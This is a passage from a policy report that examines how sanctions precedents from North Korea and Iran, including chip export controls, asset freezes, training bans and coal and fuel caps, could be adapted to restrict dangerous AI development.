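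The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is the most detailed account.

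Suppliers now need a license to send 3A090 chips to any foreign data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS had already confirmed in June that its chip controls apply based on where a company is headquartered, wherever it operates, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

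Several provisions anticipate attempts at evasion:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings.
- The license requirement also applies when a data center buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.
- US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but here a single controlled chip is enough.

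Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip orders, since BIS cannot easily take back chips it has already let out of the country. It should work on operators that want to keep expanding with American hardware, but much less well on those that already have all the chips they need.

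The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to let chips leak to other countries. US-headquartered companies are exempt in those countries if suppliers file monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule on rented chips exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements. Public comments are due by January 19, 2027, so the thresholds may still change.

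A customer could still rent from many unconnected data centers and keep each rental below the limit. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the limit may have to be a tenth the size of the run it is meant to stop. For the November rule, that would mean a limit of 1.2 million, or about 76 H100s. Cloud companies would also have to compare payments, identities and working patterns across accounts to notice that ten small ones belong to the same customer, and this would include the accounts of universities and startups that have done nothing wrong. Some of the experts thought this burden would stay small, because ordinary research uses far less compute than training a leading model.

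The legal basis is also narrow. BIS regulates exports, so it attached the new requirement to the supply of the chips rather than the rental of computing power. Data centers inside the United States are harder to cover because their chips never leave the country. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export control law to cloud services. A Security Council resolution on AI could directly ban the rental of computing power to a sanctioned country, just as Resolution 1718 already bans services related to the listed goods as well as the goods themselves.

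### Models, machines and domestic chips

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it. A buyer of centrifuge parts still has to build and operate the centrifuges, whereas a buyer of weights gets a finished model, which can cross a border in minutes without going through customs.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a control on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule deleted it. The H200 rule retains a small part of this control. If the Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the license applicant must verify that nobody will pass weights trained on them to users not named in the application.

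A UN list could include model weights, since the suppliers' lists already cover software and technical data. But an export ban could keep a sanctioned country from getting the weights only if the developer kept them secret.

A sanctioned country might also make its own chips. The remedy is to control the machines, and here the US list is extremely detailed. One entry covers lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. It applies to machines that can print features of 45 nanometers or less, and it provides a formula for working this out: a quarter of the light's wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens gathers. With light of 193 nanometers, a machine that has a layer of water under its lens reaches an aperture of about 1.35:

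0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometers

A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 can only print features down to about 52 nanometers, so it falls outside the entry. BIS also controls equipment that would let such a machine process over 1% more wafers per hour. In December 2024, BIS extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need (Federal Register, 2024).

Controls on machines slow a country down but do not stop it from using the ones it already has. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. China therefore already has a substantial chip industry, and Beijing reportedly approves some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases domestic ones. An import ban would hurt a country with no advanced chip factories,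 such as North Korea, much more.

BIS also tries to stop foreign designers from having controlled chips made abroad. It presumes that an advanced processor from a designer it has not approved is a data center chip under 3A090.a, and the factory must prove otherwise before it can ship without a license. The November rule left factories fewer ways to prove it. Under the Council's catch-all clause for North Korea, by contrast, unlisted goods are legal until a government determines otherwise, so a government can keep a sale legal by not investigating it. A presumption like the American one would remove that advantage.

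### Who would keep the list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

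The two countries that matter most for AI therefore have different lists. Washington mainly controls chips and the machines that make them, and has just dropped its control on models. Beijing proposes to control models and know-how, but would exempt remote use of finished models. The remote use that Washington is trying to restrict is the rental of chips. Turning either list into an international one would take a great deal of negotiation.

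The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a difficult place for that negotiation, although its lists already cover electronics and computers. It works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. Its members do not include China or Taiwan, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The United States has already begun to work around the arrangement. In September 2024, BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment after what it called extensive discussions with international partners (Federal Register, 2024).

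A new suppliers' group could start small, as the NSG did with seven states in 1975. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover most of the supply of chip designs, manufacturing, memory and chipmaking machines, and they could probably agree on a list fairly quickly. Turning that list into UN law would be harder, since China has a veto and would see that the list was written largely to restrain Chinese companies. China accepted the MTCR's list in 2006, but only for trade with North Korea and Iran.

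Security Council resolutions are addressed to UN member states, and Taiwan is not one. A chip control list adopted by the Council would therefore not formally bind the most important chip manufacturer, although Taiwan has voluntarily followed the sanctions on North Korea and might do the same with the list.

Whoever wrote the list would also need to revise it often. The United States announced its global framework for chip exports in January 2025, abandoned enforcement that May, relaxed the rules for the H200 in January 2026 and restricted rented chips in November. A sanctions committee could not keep up with changes this frequent, because all fifteen members must consent to each one.

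A better procedure could follow the procurement channel for Iran, in which a recommended sale went ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. The Council could let a technical body revise the chip and compute limits every six months, with each revision taking effect unless the Council voted to stop it. The permanent members would have to agree to this procedure only once, but the United States and China would be giving up control over thresholds that each now sets for itself.

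## Asset freezes and financial restrictions

Unlike a control list, which restricts particular goods, an asset freeze restricts particular people and companies, whatever they want to buy. When the Security Council or its committee designates a company, every state must freeze the company's money and property on its territory and stop anyone there from giving the company funds or "economic resources". The company still owns its frozen assets but cannot spend them, sell them or borrow against them.

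### How a name gets onto the list

Any UN member may propose a name to the 1718 Committee. According to the UN Security Council's *Sanctions List Materials*, the proposing state must submit evidence that the target meets the criteria and details of any links to parties already on the list. For a company, it should also supply any known addresses, subsidiaries, fronts, tax numbers and bank accounts, so that banks can distinguish it from companies with similar names. The committee then has five working days to decide by consensus, or as few as two in an urgent case. If it approves, the UN Secretariat updates the list that banks use to screen customers and payments.

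Few names have come through this procedure. The Council can also name targets itself in a resolution, and it appears from United Nations figures to have named 74 of the 80 people and 42 of the 75 entities on the North Korea list this way. The committee added the other 39 names on five occasions between 2009 and 2018. The permanent members probably found it easier to agree on names when they were already negotiating a resolution, usually after a nuclear or missile test.

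One member can hold up a proposal for much longer than five days. On December 5, 2025, the United States asked the committee to list seven ships. China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A freeze works best when the owner doesn't expect it, and six months is enough time to sell or rename a ship.

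The UN committee last changed the North Korea list on November 13, 2026, when it amended one entry and added no names, according to *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) on the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions. The UN announced the change by email three days later. Canadian law adopts such changes immediately, Mr. Sanctions reports, while the European Union writes UN names into its own regulations.

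The UN's Iran sanctions list contains 43 people and 78 entities. The UN Secretariat restored it on September 27, 2025, with the names it had held before the 2015 nuclear deal, according to SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated*. Two days later, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1982* (2025) put names from the restored list back into EU law. The first person in its annex is Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear scientist whom Israel had killed that June. According to Security Council Report, the United States asked to update entries on the UN list in April 2026, but China and Russia apparently opposed the request.

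### Companies behind the name

The resolutions extend a freeze to any business that a designated company owns or controls, but they do not specify how large a stake counts as ownership or what counts as control. Governments and banks have to decide case by case, often with little information.

The entry that the committee amended in November, for example, names the Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies, which sent North Korean workers abroad to build statues and monuments. The entry lists one alias, an address at a Pyongyang hotel and 15 countries where the group reportedly did business, but it names no local companies there. A bank in Namibia must therefore find out for itself whether a construction firm that wants an account belongs to Mansudae.

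A shipping case shows how quickly a sanctioned company can put its assets under other names. In July 2013, Panama stopped a North Korean freighter with Cuban weapons, including two fighter jets, hidden under sacks of sugar. The 1718 Committee designated the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, on July 28, 2014. The panel of experts reported in early 2015 that 13 of the company's 14 ships had since acquired new registered owners and managers. Most of the fleet had continued to call at or sail near foreign ports, and no state had frozen any of the ships.

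The asset freeze had covered the ships all along because Ocean Maritime Management still controlled them, but the papers port officials saw named companies that were not on any sanctions list. These new names let ships avoid the freeze for up to 19 months. In March 2016, the UN Security Council listed the fleet ship by ship in resolution 2270 and stated that these ships were economic resources subject to the freeze.

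Listing the ships individually helped because a ship keeps the same registration number for life, even if its owner renames it. Shell companies have no permanent identifier, so the committee needs a new statement of evidence each time one is replaced.

### From watching banks to cutting them off

For Iran, the Council began by calling on states, in resolution 1803 of 2008, to exercise vigilance over their banks' dealings with Iranian banks. Resolution 1929 of 2010 then required states to make their companies, including banks, exercise vigilance when doing business with any company incorporated in Iran, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the business could contribute to the prohibited programs. It also called on states to bar new branches of Iranian banks under a similar condition.

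Vigilance depends on what a bank can see, and a false invoice that names an ordinary factory gives it no grounds for suspicion.

The Council initially took a similar approach to North Korea. Resolution 1874 of 2009 concerned financial services that could contribute to the weapons programs, so someone still had to judge what a payment was for. In March 2016, resolution 2270 largely removed the need for that judgment. It required states to close all branches and subsidiaries of North Korean banks on their territory, and to end joint ventures and correspondent relationships with these banks. In a correspondent relationship, a bank holds an account at a foreign bank so that it can make payments abroad. Without such an account, a North Korean bank cannot easily pay a foreign supplier, whatever the goods are.

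That November, Resolution 2321 gave states 90 days to close their banks' offices and accounts inside North Korea. It banned export credits, guarantees and insurance for trade with the country, and required states to expel anyone they found to be working for a North Korean bank. It also limited North Korean embassies and diplomats to one bank account each.

These rules are much easier to apply than a duty of vigilance, because a bank can tell whether another bank is North Korean. But the rules made front companies more valuable. A North Korean buyer that can't pay through its own bank needs a foreign company with its own account, or a form of money that doesn't go through banks. In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned eight people and two entities for laundering money from North Korean schemes that included cybercrime and fraudulent IT work.

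The Treasury acted under American law, and other governments increasingly use their own laws while the UN committee adds no names. According to Reddy (2026), in *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, the EU listed North Korean and Russian targets in October 2026 for supporting North Korea's weapons programs. They were part of a package of 1,569 people and entities, mostly in Russia's arms industry. The package is ten times as long as the UN's whole North Korea list, but it binds only people and companies under EU jurisdiction.

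### What a freeze would reach in AI

If the Council designated an AI developer, banks abroad would freeze its accounts and customers abroad could no longer pay it. The developer would soon have trouble paying foreign staff and suppliers.

A developer under an asset freeze would probably lose its cloud contracts too. The UN describes frozen assets as including intangible ones and anything that "may be used to obtain funds, goods or services". Rented computing power seems to fit, since a developer can use it to run a model and charge for access. A cloud company would then have to cut the developer off completely, whereas the American rule on rented chips still allows smaller rentals.

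Chip purchases through subsidiaries would be harder to stop. The freeze would cover a subsidiary from the first day, but a chip distributor would have to know who owned the subsidiary. A developer could also buy through a company in which it held no shares, as Ocean Maritime Management's ships sailed under other companies' names.

Investors would keep their existing shares but could not lawfully put new money into the company. Banning new investment could do more damage than freezing the company's bank balance, because leading developers depend on outside capital to pay for data centers.

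However, a freeze might not reach the developer's most important assets. It does not delete model weights or remove what the staff have learned, and foreign governments cannot freeze a data center in the developer's home country. North Korea's trading companies had to buy abroad and pay through foreign banks, so other states could act against them. A developer with chips, electricity and customers at home could keep working as long as its own government ignored the freeze.

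### The US Entity List

The closest existing measure is the Entity List, on which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods and technology. BIS can add a company without any other government's consent. But listing restricts a company's supplies without freezing its assets. BIS listed Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong.

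Until September 2025, the Entity List was also weaker than a UN freeze because it did not automatically cover the subsidiaries of the companies it named. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. That two-year delay was longer than the one for Ocean Maritime Management's ships, even though BIS needed no consensus and the subsidiaries were not secret.

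BIS then introduced the Affiliates Rule, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes as closing a loophole and matching the test that the US Treasury uses for its own sanctions. The rule extends the restrictions to any company that listed companies own by at least 50%, directly or indirectly, alone or together, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip buyer and another owns 25%, the buyer is covered:

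30% + 25% = 55%

The rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter:

50% × 50% = 25%

A supplier can apply this test if it can find out who the shareholders are, but an owner can escape it by selling down to 49%. The UN's test is harder to escape, because an owner who sells most of the shares but still chooses the directors remains in control. It is also harder to apply, since an outsider may find out who owns a company without learning who runs it. A resolution on AI could use both tests, with an automatic freeze at 50% and a case-by-case decision below that.

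The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. In November 2025, the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Manufacturers worldwide need these metals for magnets and electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspensions by two months, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities.

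The suspension matters less than it seems for the most advanced AI chips, because under the separate headquarters test, a new subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for them even if it is not listed. This largely solves the problem of new names, if the supplier can trace the parent. But the test restricts every company from a country, including those that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

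### Freezing a company that others depend on

The Council's designation of Mansudae harmed no foreign economy, but freezing the assets of a large AI developer could. Foreign pension funds may own its shares, cloud companies may have built data centers for it, and businesses in many countries may use its models in their daily work. A freeze would make all of them stop dealing with it at once.

In April 2018, the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions, which work like an asset freeze, on Rusal, a Russian company that produced about 6% of the world's aluminum. Aluminum prices rose roughly 30% in two weeks, and European manufacturers feared they would run out. The Treasury repeatedly postponed the deadline for ending business with Rusal. It lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after the company's main shareholder, Oleg Deripaska, agreed to cut his stake in its parent company from about 70% to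 below 45%.

A freeze on an AI developer would need similar provisions. The Council could give customers a set period to move to other suppliers, exempt hospitals and other essential users, and say exactly which training the developer must stop to get off the list. It should settle these questions before the freeze begins.

The existing UN procedure would make such a bargain difficult. A listed company can apply for removal through the UN's Focal Point for Delisting, or ask a government to take up its case, but the committee again decides by consensus. The United States and China are permanent members of the committee, so either could keep its own developers off the list. A developer from another country would have no such protection, and a single member could keep its assets frozen even after it had stopped the prohibited training.

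## Bans on specialized training and scientific cooperation

A weapons program keeps its scientists and their knowledge when its assets are frozen. The Security Council therefore also tried to limit what Iranians and North Koreans could learn from foreigners. In 2006 it asked governments to impose such limits, and in 2016 it adopted binding bans on teaching and joint research for North Korea.

### From training on machines to whole disciplines

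The first sanctions resolutions banned training connected with particular goods. Under resolution 1718, states must stop their nationals from teaching North Koreans to make, maintain or use an item on the control lists, and resolution 1737 set a similar rule for Iran. These rules cover a course on operating a banned machine tool, but not a master's degree in nuclear physics, which isn't connected with any particular item.

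Paragraph 17 of resolution 1737 was the Council's first attempt to fill this gap. It called upon states to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons. The paragraph named no disciplines, and "calls upon" does not ordinarily bind states. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), required states to report within 60 days on what they had done about paragraph 17. But it left that paragraph out of the list of measures whose violation the 1737 Committee was to examine, so the committee had no instructions to respond if a government reported that it had done nothing.

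The Council repeated the request for North Korea in *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, this time for disciplines that "could" contribute. In March 2016, it turned the request into a binding ban and named specific disciplines for the first time.

| Resolution | Nationals | Opening verb | Disciplines named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737 (2006) | Iranian | "Calls upon" | None |
| 1874 (2009) | North Korean | "Calls upon" | None |
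| 2270 (March 2016) | North Korean | "Decides" | Advanced physics; advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences; geospatial navigation; nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering |
| 2321 (November 2016) | North Korean | "Clarifies" | Advanced materials science; advanced chemical, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering |

Both lists are open-ended, because resolution 2270 adds "related disciplines" and resolution 2321 adds "but is not limited to". The ban applies to teaching on a state's territory or by its nationals, according to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). Canada, for example, must stop a Canadian professor from teaching nuclear engineering in Pyongyang. It must also keep North Korean citizens out of such courses in Toronto, even if they have lived there for years.

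The Council probably listed computer simulation because engineers use it to design warheads and missiles with fewer physical tests. The phrase "related computer sciences" arguably covers part of AI research already. Engineers routinely train neural networks to imitate slow physics simulations, and a course on that technique would be hard to separate from one on advanced simulation. A course on language models is a less obvious case, and would depend on whether a government thought the models could help a weapons engineer. That becomes easier to argue as the models improve at mathematics and programming.

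### Joint research with North Korea

A joint research project can pass on as much knowledge as a course. In November 2016, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* (2016) ordered states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone whom North Korea officially sponsors or who represents it. Medical exchanges are exempt. Other projects can go ahead in one of two ways:

- In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the 1718 Committee must first find that the project will not contribute to the nuclear or missile programs.
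- In every other field, the foreign partner's own government may make that finding, as long as it notifies the committee in advance.

AI is not in the first group. If a Swiss computer scientist wanted to write a paper on image recognition with a colleague at a state university in Pyongyang, Switzerland could approve the project on its own. A project that used AI to read X-rays might count as a medical exchange and need no approval.

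This rule has one advantage over the catch-all clause for goods, which a government can avoid applying by not investigating the buyer. Joint research is illegal until somebody determines that it is harmless, so the ban stays in place if a government does nothing.

These bans are much harder to enforce than bans on goods, because drafts that researchers email each other don't pass through customs. Hyuk Kim, a fellow at the North Korea research group 38 North, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that governments need to monitor international scientific collaboration as well as the movement of goods. Published collaborations are easy to find because a joint paper normally names its authors and their universities, but informal advice leaves no such record, and neither does a paper that omits the North Korean author.

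Kim also doubts that an AI project's stated purpose reliably indicates its risk. Developers can retrain a finished model for a new task with only a small amount of new data. In one study Kim cites, researchers adapted a surveillance model that recognized people in daylight to work at night, using only infrared images. A weapons program could similarly adapt civilian software that detects objects from a drone. A government that approves a harmless joint project in image recognition may therefore be approving most of the work needed for a military one.

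### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

The Netherlands was unusually strict in applying paragraph 17 of resolution 1737. In 2008 it barred Iranian nationals from parts of certain master's programs and from five nuclear sites, including the research reactors at Delft and Petten, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear energy. For a time, Twente University refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures. According to DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010), the broadcaster NOS reported that no other country had such a ban.

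A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all with both Dutch and Iranian nationality, challenged the ban and won in three courts. The district court in The Hague ruled in February 2010 that the government had no objective and reasonable justification for singling out Iranians and had therefore violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The appeal court agreed in April 2011. Foreign minister Rosenthal then wrote to the lower house of parliament that the state would appeal again because, in the government's view, the distinction by nationality followed directly from resolution 1737. Paragraph 17 of the resolution does refer to Iranian nationals, which gives this view some support. But the minister's letter also described the paragraph as an obligation, although the Security Council had only "called upon" states to act.

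The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's appeal on December 14, 2012. It held that the Netherlands could carry out the UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently from other people, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012). The state had said this was impossible, but the court was unconvinced because other countries had done it.

The ruling also matters for sanctions in general. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its other treaty obligations, so a government might hope that a Security Council resolution would protect it from human rights claims. But according to Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, the Supreme Court decided that Dutch judges could fully review national measures that implement Council resolutions. Busstra, who worked at the Dutch foreign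 ministry, criticizes the court for following two European courts too readily instead of developing its own reasoning. Other European judges could still take the same approach to a resolution on AI.

The Dutch government took most of a year to respond. In February 2013, Iranians still needed permits for nine master's degrees, according to DutchNews' *The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students* (2013). That October the government issued a new rule, published in the government gazette as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013). It required students and researchers of every nationality to get an exemption, but only for the most advanced subjects. It listed six at Delft University of Technology, including reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. The rule did not cover bachelor's programs. The education minister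 had to grant an exemption unless the risk of helping Iran's nuclear or missile work was unacceptably high.

Dutch institutions submitted more than 2,000 exemption requests in five years under the rules on Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the government refused 15, or less than 1%, according to *Knowledge embargo*, an article in VU Amsterdam's newspaper, Ad Valvas. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the system works, because some people with links to a weapons program may never have applied, and nobody knows how much those refused would have learned.

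The Netherlands expanded the list after UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. The new rule, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026), names 14 fields for Iran. The first 11, which include advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences, are those the Security Council had named for North Korea. The Netherlands thus applied the Council's North Korea list to Iran without a new resolution.

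The 2026 rule again applies to all nationalities, and officials ask whether an applicant has a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. Iranians are more likely than others to have one, so they will probably still face more refusals. But officials now have to cite something about the applicant other than nationality, which seems an improvement.

### Which AI subjects a ban could name

A ban on teaching "artificial intelligence" would cover far too much. Kim compares AI to a field of study, because people use its methods in almost every industry. The United States ran into this problem in 2020, when it introduced a control on certain software for analyzing satellite and aerial images. One criterion was the use of a deep convolutional neural network to detect objects. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this just described a standard technique for classifying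 images.

The six Delft subjects suggest that a list of specific topics would work better. An AI list could name the training of large general-purpose models, methods for running one training job on thousands of chips, and the design of AI chips. It could leave out introductory courses and the use of AI in fields such as medicine. Such a list goes out of date quickly, so universities would have to report changes in their courses, as Dutch universities must.

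Much of the relevant skill is in companies, where engineers learn by working on large training runs, so a ban on university teaching would miss many of the best teachers. The Dutch rule of 2013 covers anyone who passes on sensitive knowledge, including businesses, and an AI version would likewise need to cover jobs and internships. The UN Security Council's later order to send North Korean workers home already limits learning through jobs abroad.

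A ban on teaching cannot stop people from reading published papers. A student in Pyongyang who downloads a paper on a new AI training method receives no specialized teaching, and the paper's author has not cooperated with North Korea. Open model weights leave an even larger gap in the ban. Such a ban can therefore restrict only knowledge that researchers have not published, including the practical judgment they gain from experience.

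### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deals with this problem by restricting the research before anyone can publish it. Governments would ban work that makes general AI models more capable or would make the agreement harder to verify. They would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The ban could later extend to other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

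MIRI's researchers write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary here because better algorithms would undermine any limit on compute, sometimes suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another invention of that size, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, while using little more than half of the proposed limit of 10^24:

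4 × 10^24 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.56 × 10^24

Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. Developers could use only approved methods in these runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The UN bans restrict what Iranians and North Koreans may learn, while MIRI's agreement would restrict research in every member country, starting with the United States and China. This would avoid most of the discrimination that the Dutch courts objected to, but it would limit academic freedom much more. The Netherlands faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in 2013, when it stopped singling out Iranians and began requiring everyone to get an exemption. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments could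 abuse the power to track researchers, though they expect uncontrolled superintelligence to concentrate power far more.

### Whether skill is a bottleneck

The best reason to accept these drawbacks would be that dangerous AI development depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing the work and cannot easily write down. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. If so, a country that can neither train such people abroad nor hire them would find it hard to catch up, even with access to every published paper.

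The sanctions on Iran and North Korea provide little evidence about whether training bans work. The ban on specialized training for North Koreans became binding almost ten years after the country's first nuclear test. By then, the country clearly had weapons scientists of its own. Its next nuclear test, six months later, doesn't show that the ban failed, because a ban on education would take years to have any effect. Iran could also train people at home. When the Security Council first froze Iranians' assets in 2006, its list included the rector of Malek Ashtar University of Defence Technology, whom the resolution connected with experiments on beryllium.

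A training ban would therefore have to start before the target had many experienced researchers. It might slow a country just beginning to build an AI program, but it would come far too late for China. Skill may also become less scarce, since AI models already write much of the leading developers' code, and a sanctioned country would need fewer trained people if it obtained a model that could do AI research.

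## From targeted to sectoral sanctions on North Korea, 2016 to 2017

Control lists, asset freezes and training bans all target a weapons program. North Korea had tested three nuclear devices despite these measures by the end of 2015, and in 2016 the UN Security Council began to restrict the economy that funded the program. It used sectoral sanctions, which ban or cap a whole branch of trade, such as coal or fuel, regardless of who is buying or selling. The Council's reasoning, set out in the preamble to *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, was that money from coal, textiles, seafood and North Koreans working abroad contributes to the weapons programs.

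The Council unanimously adopted five sectoral resolutions in less than two years, each after a nuclear test or the launch of a long-range missile.

| Resolution | Trigger | Days to adoption | Main limits on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | Nuclear test, January 6, 2016 | 56 | Coal and iron exports only for "livelihood purposes" |
| 2321 | Nuclear test, September 9, 2016 | 82 | Coal exports capped at 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year |
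| 2371 | Missile launches, July 3 and 28, 2017 | 33 from the first, 8 from the second | No exports of coal, iron, lead or seafood |
| 2375 | Nuclear test, September 3, 2017 | 8 | No textile exports; refined fuel imports capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 | Missile launch, November 28, 2017 | 24 | Refined fuel cap cut to 500,000 barrels; no machinery imports; workers home within 24 months |

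### How an exemption for coal became a ban

Coal was North Korea's most valuable export. It brought in about a third of the country's export revenue between 2010 and 2015, and China bought at least 97% of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China’s Imports of Coal*. Resolution 2270 required all states to stop importing North Korean coal, but exempted purchases "exclusively for livelihood purposes" that did not fund the weapons programs. From April to November 2016, China imported 15.0 million tonnes, 6.5% more than in the same months of 2015.

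The exemption failed partly because nobody had defined it. The resolution did not specify whose livelihood counted, and China argued that its imports qualified because the coal was used to generate energy, according to 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016). Chinese companies only had to sign a letter stating that their purchases met the condition, and it is unclear whether officials checked these letters. A stricter definition would probably not have helped much. A coal importer can't find out how North Korea spends the money, and even if the coal revenue pays for food, the government can then spend more of its other income on missiles.

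Resolution 2321 kept the livelihood condition for coal but added a cap. From 2017, all states together could import no more than 7.5 million tonnes a year, or $400,870,018 worth, whichever was lower. The two limits meet at this price:

$400,870,018 ÷ 7,500,000 tonnes ≈ $53.45 a tonne

China had recently paid about $51 a tonne, so the tonnage limit would apply first. If the price rose to $80, the dollar limit would apply instead and North Korea could sell only about 5 million tonnes, so higher prices could not bring it more money. The cap was meant to cut coal shipments by $700 million, or more than 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hit With New Sanctions*.

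Each state importing North Korean coal had to report its tonnage to the 1718 Committee every month. The committee's secretary would warn all states when imports reached 75%, 90% and 95% of the cap, and at 95% states had to stop buying for the rest of the year. The panel of experts had to estimate the average coal price each month so the secretary could calculate the dollar total. 38 North expected a dispute over whether to use the world price or the lower price that Chinese companies actually paid.

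The method came from earlier American sanctions on Iran's oil. In 2012 the United States persuaded Iran's customers to stop or limit their purchases, and by 2015 Iran's crude exports had fallen from about 2.5 million barrels a day to 1 million. Iran had about ten major customers, mostly states or state companies, whereas North Korea's coal went to hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese firms. Beijing would have to stop all of them from buying partway through the year, which 38 North thought unlikely.

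China went further than that forecast, at least on paper. In February 2017 it announced that it would import no more North Korean coal that year, so the full ban in resolution 2371 that August required less change from China than it would have a year before. The ban was also easier to apply, because all North Korean coal was now illegal and customs officers no longer had to judge the purpose of a shipment or know the running total. Russian coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin remained exempt.

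### Fuel, textiles and workers

In September 2017 the Council began to limit North Korea's fuel supply. Resolution 2375 allowed 500,000 barrels of refined products, such as diesel and gasoline, for the last three months of the year, and 2 million barrels a year after that. An American diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that this would cut imports by about half. Resolution 2397 reduced the annual cap to 500,000 barrels before the 2 million barrel cap had taken effect. If the diplomat was right, North Korea could legally buy about an eighth of what it had bought before.

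Nobody knew how much fuel North Korea was importing to begin with, because estimates differed by more than 20%, according to 38 North's *UNSCR 2375* (2017). North Korea could also replace some of the oil with coal, which it had plenty of because it could no longer export it.

The Council restricted crude oil less severely. Resolution 2375 barred each supplier from exceeding its sales of the previous twelve months but required no reports, so 38 North described the limit as being on the honor system. Resolution 2397 replaced it with a fixed cap of 4 million barrels a year and required suppliers to report every 90 days.

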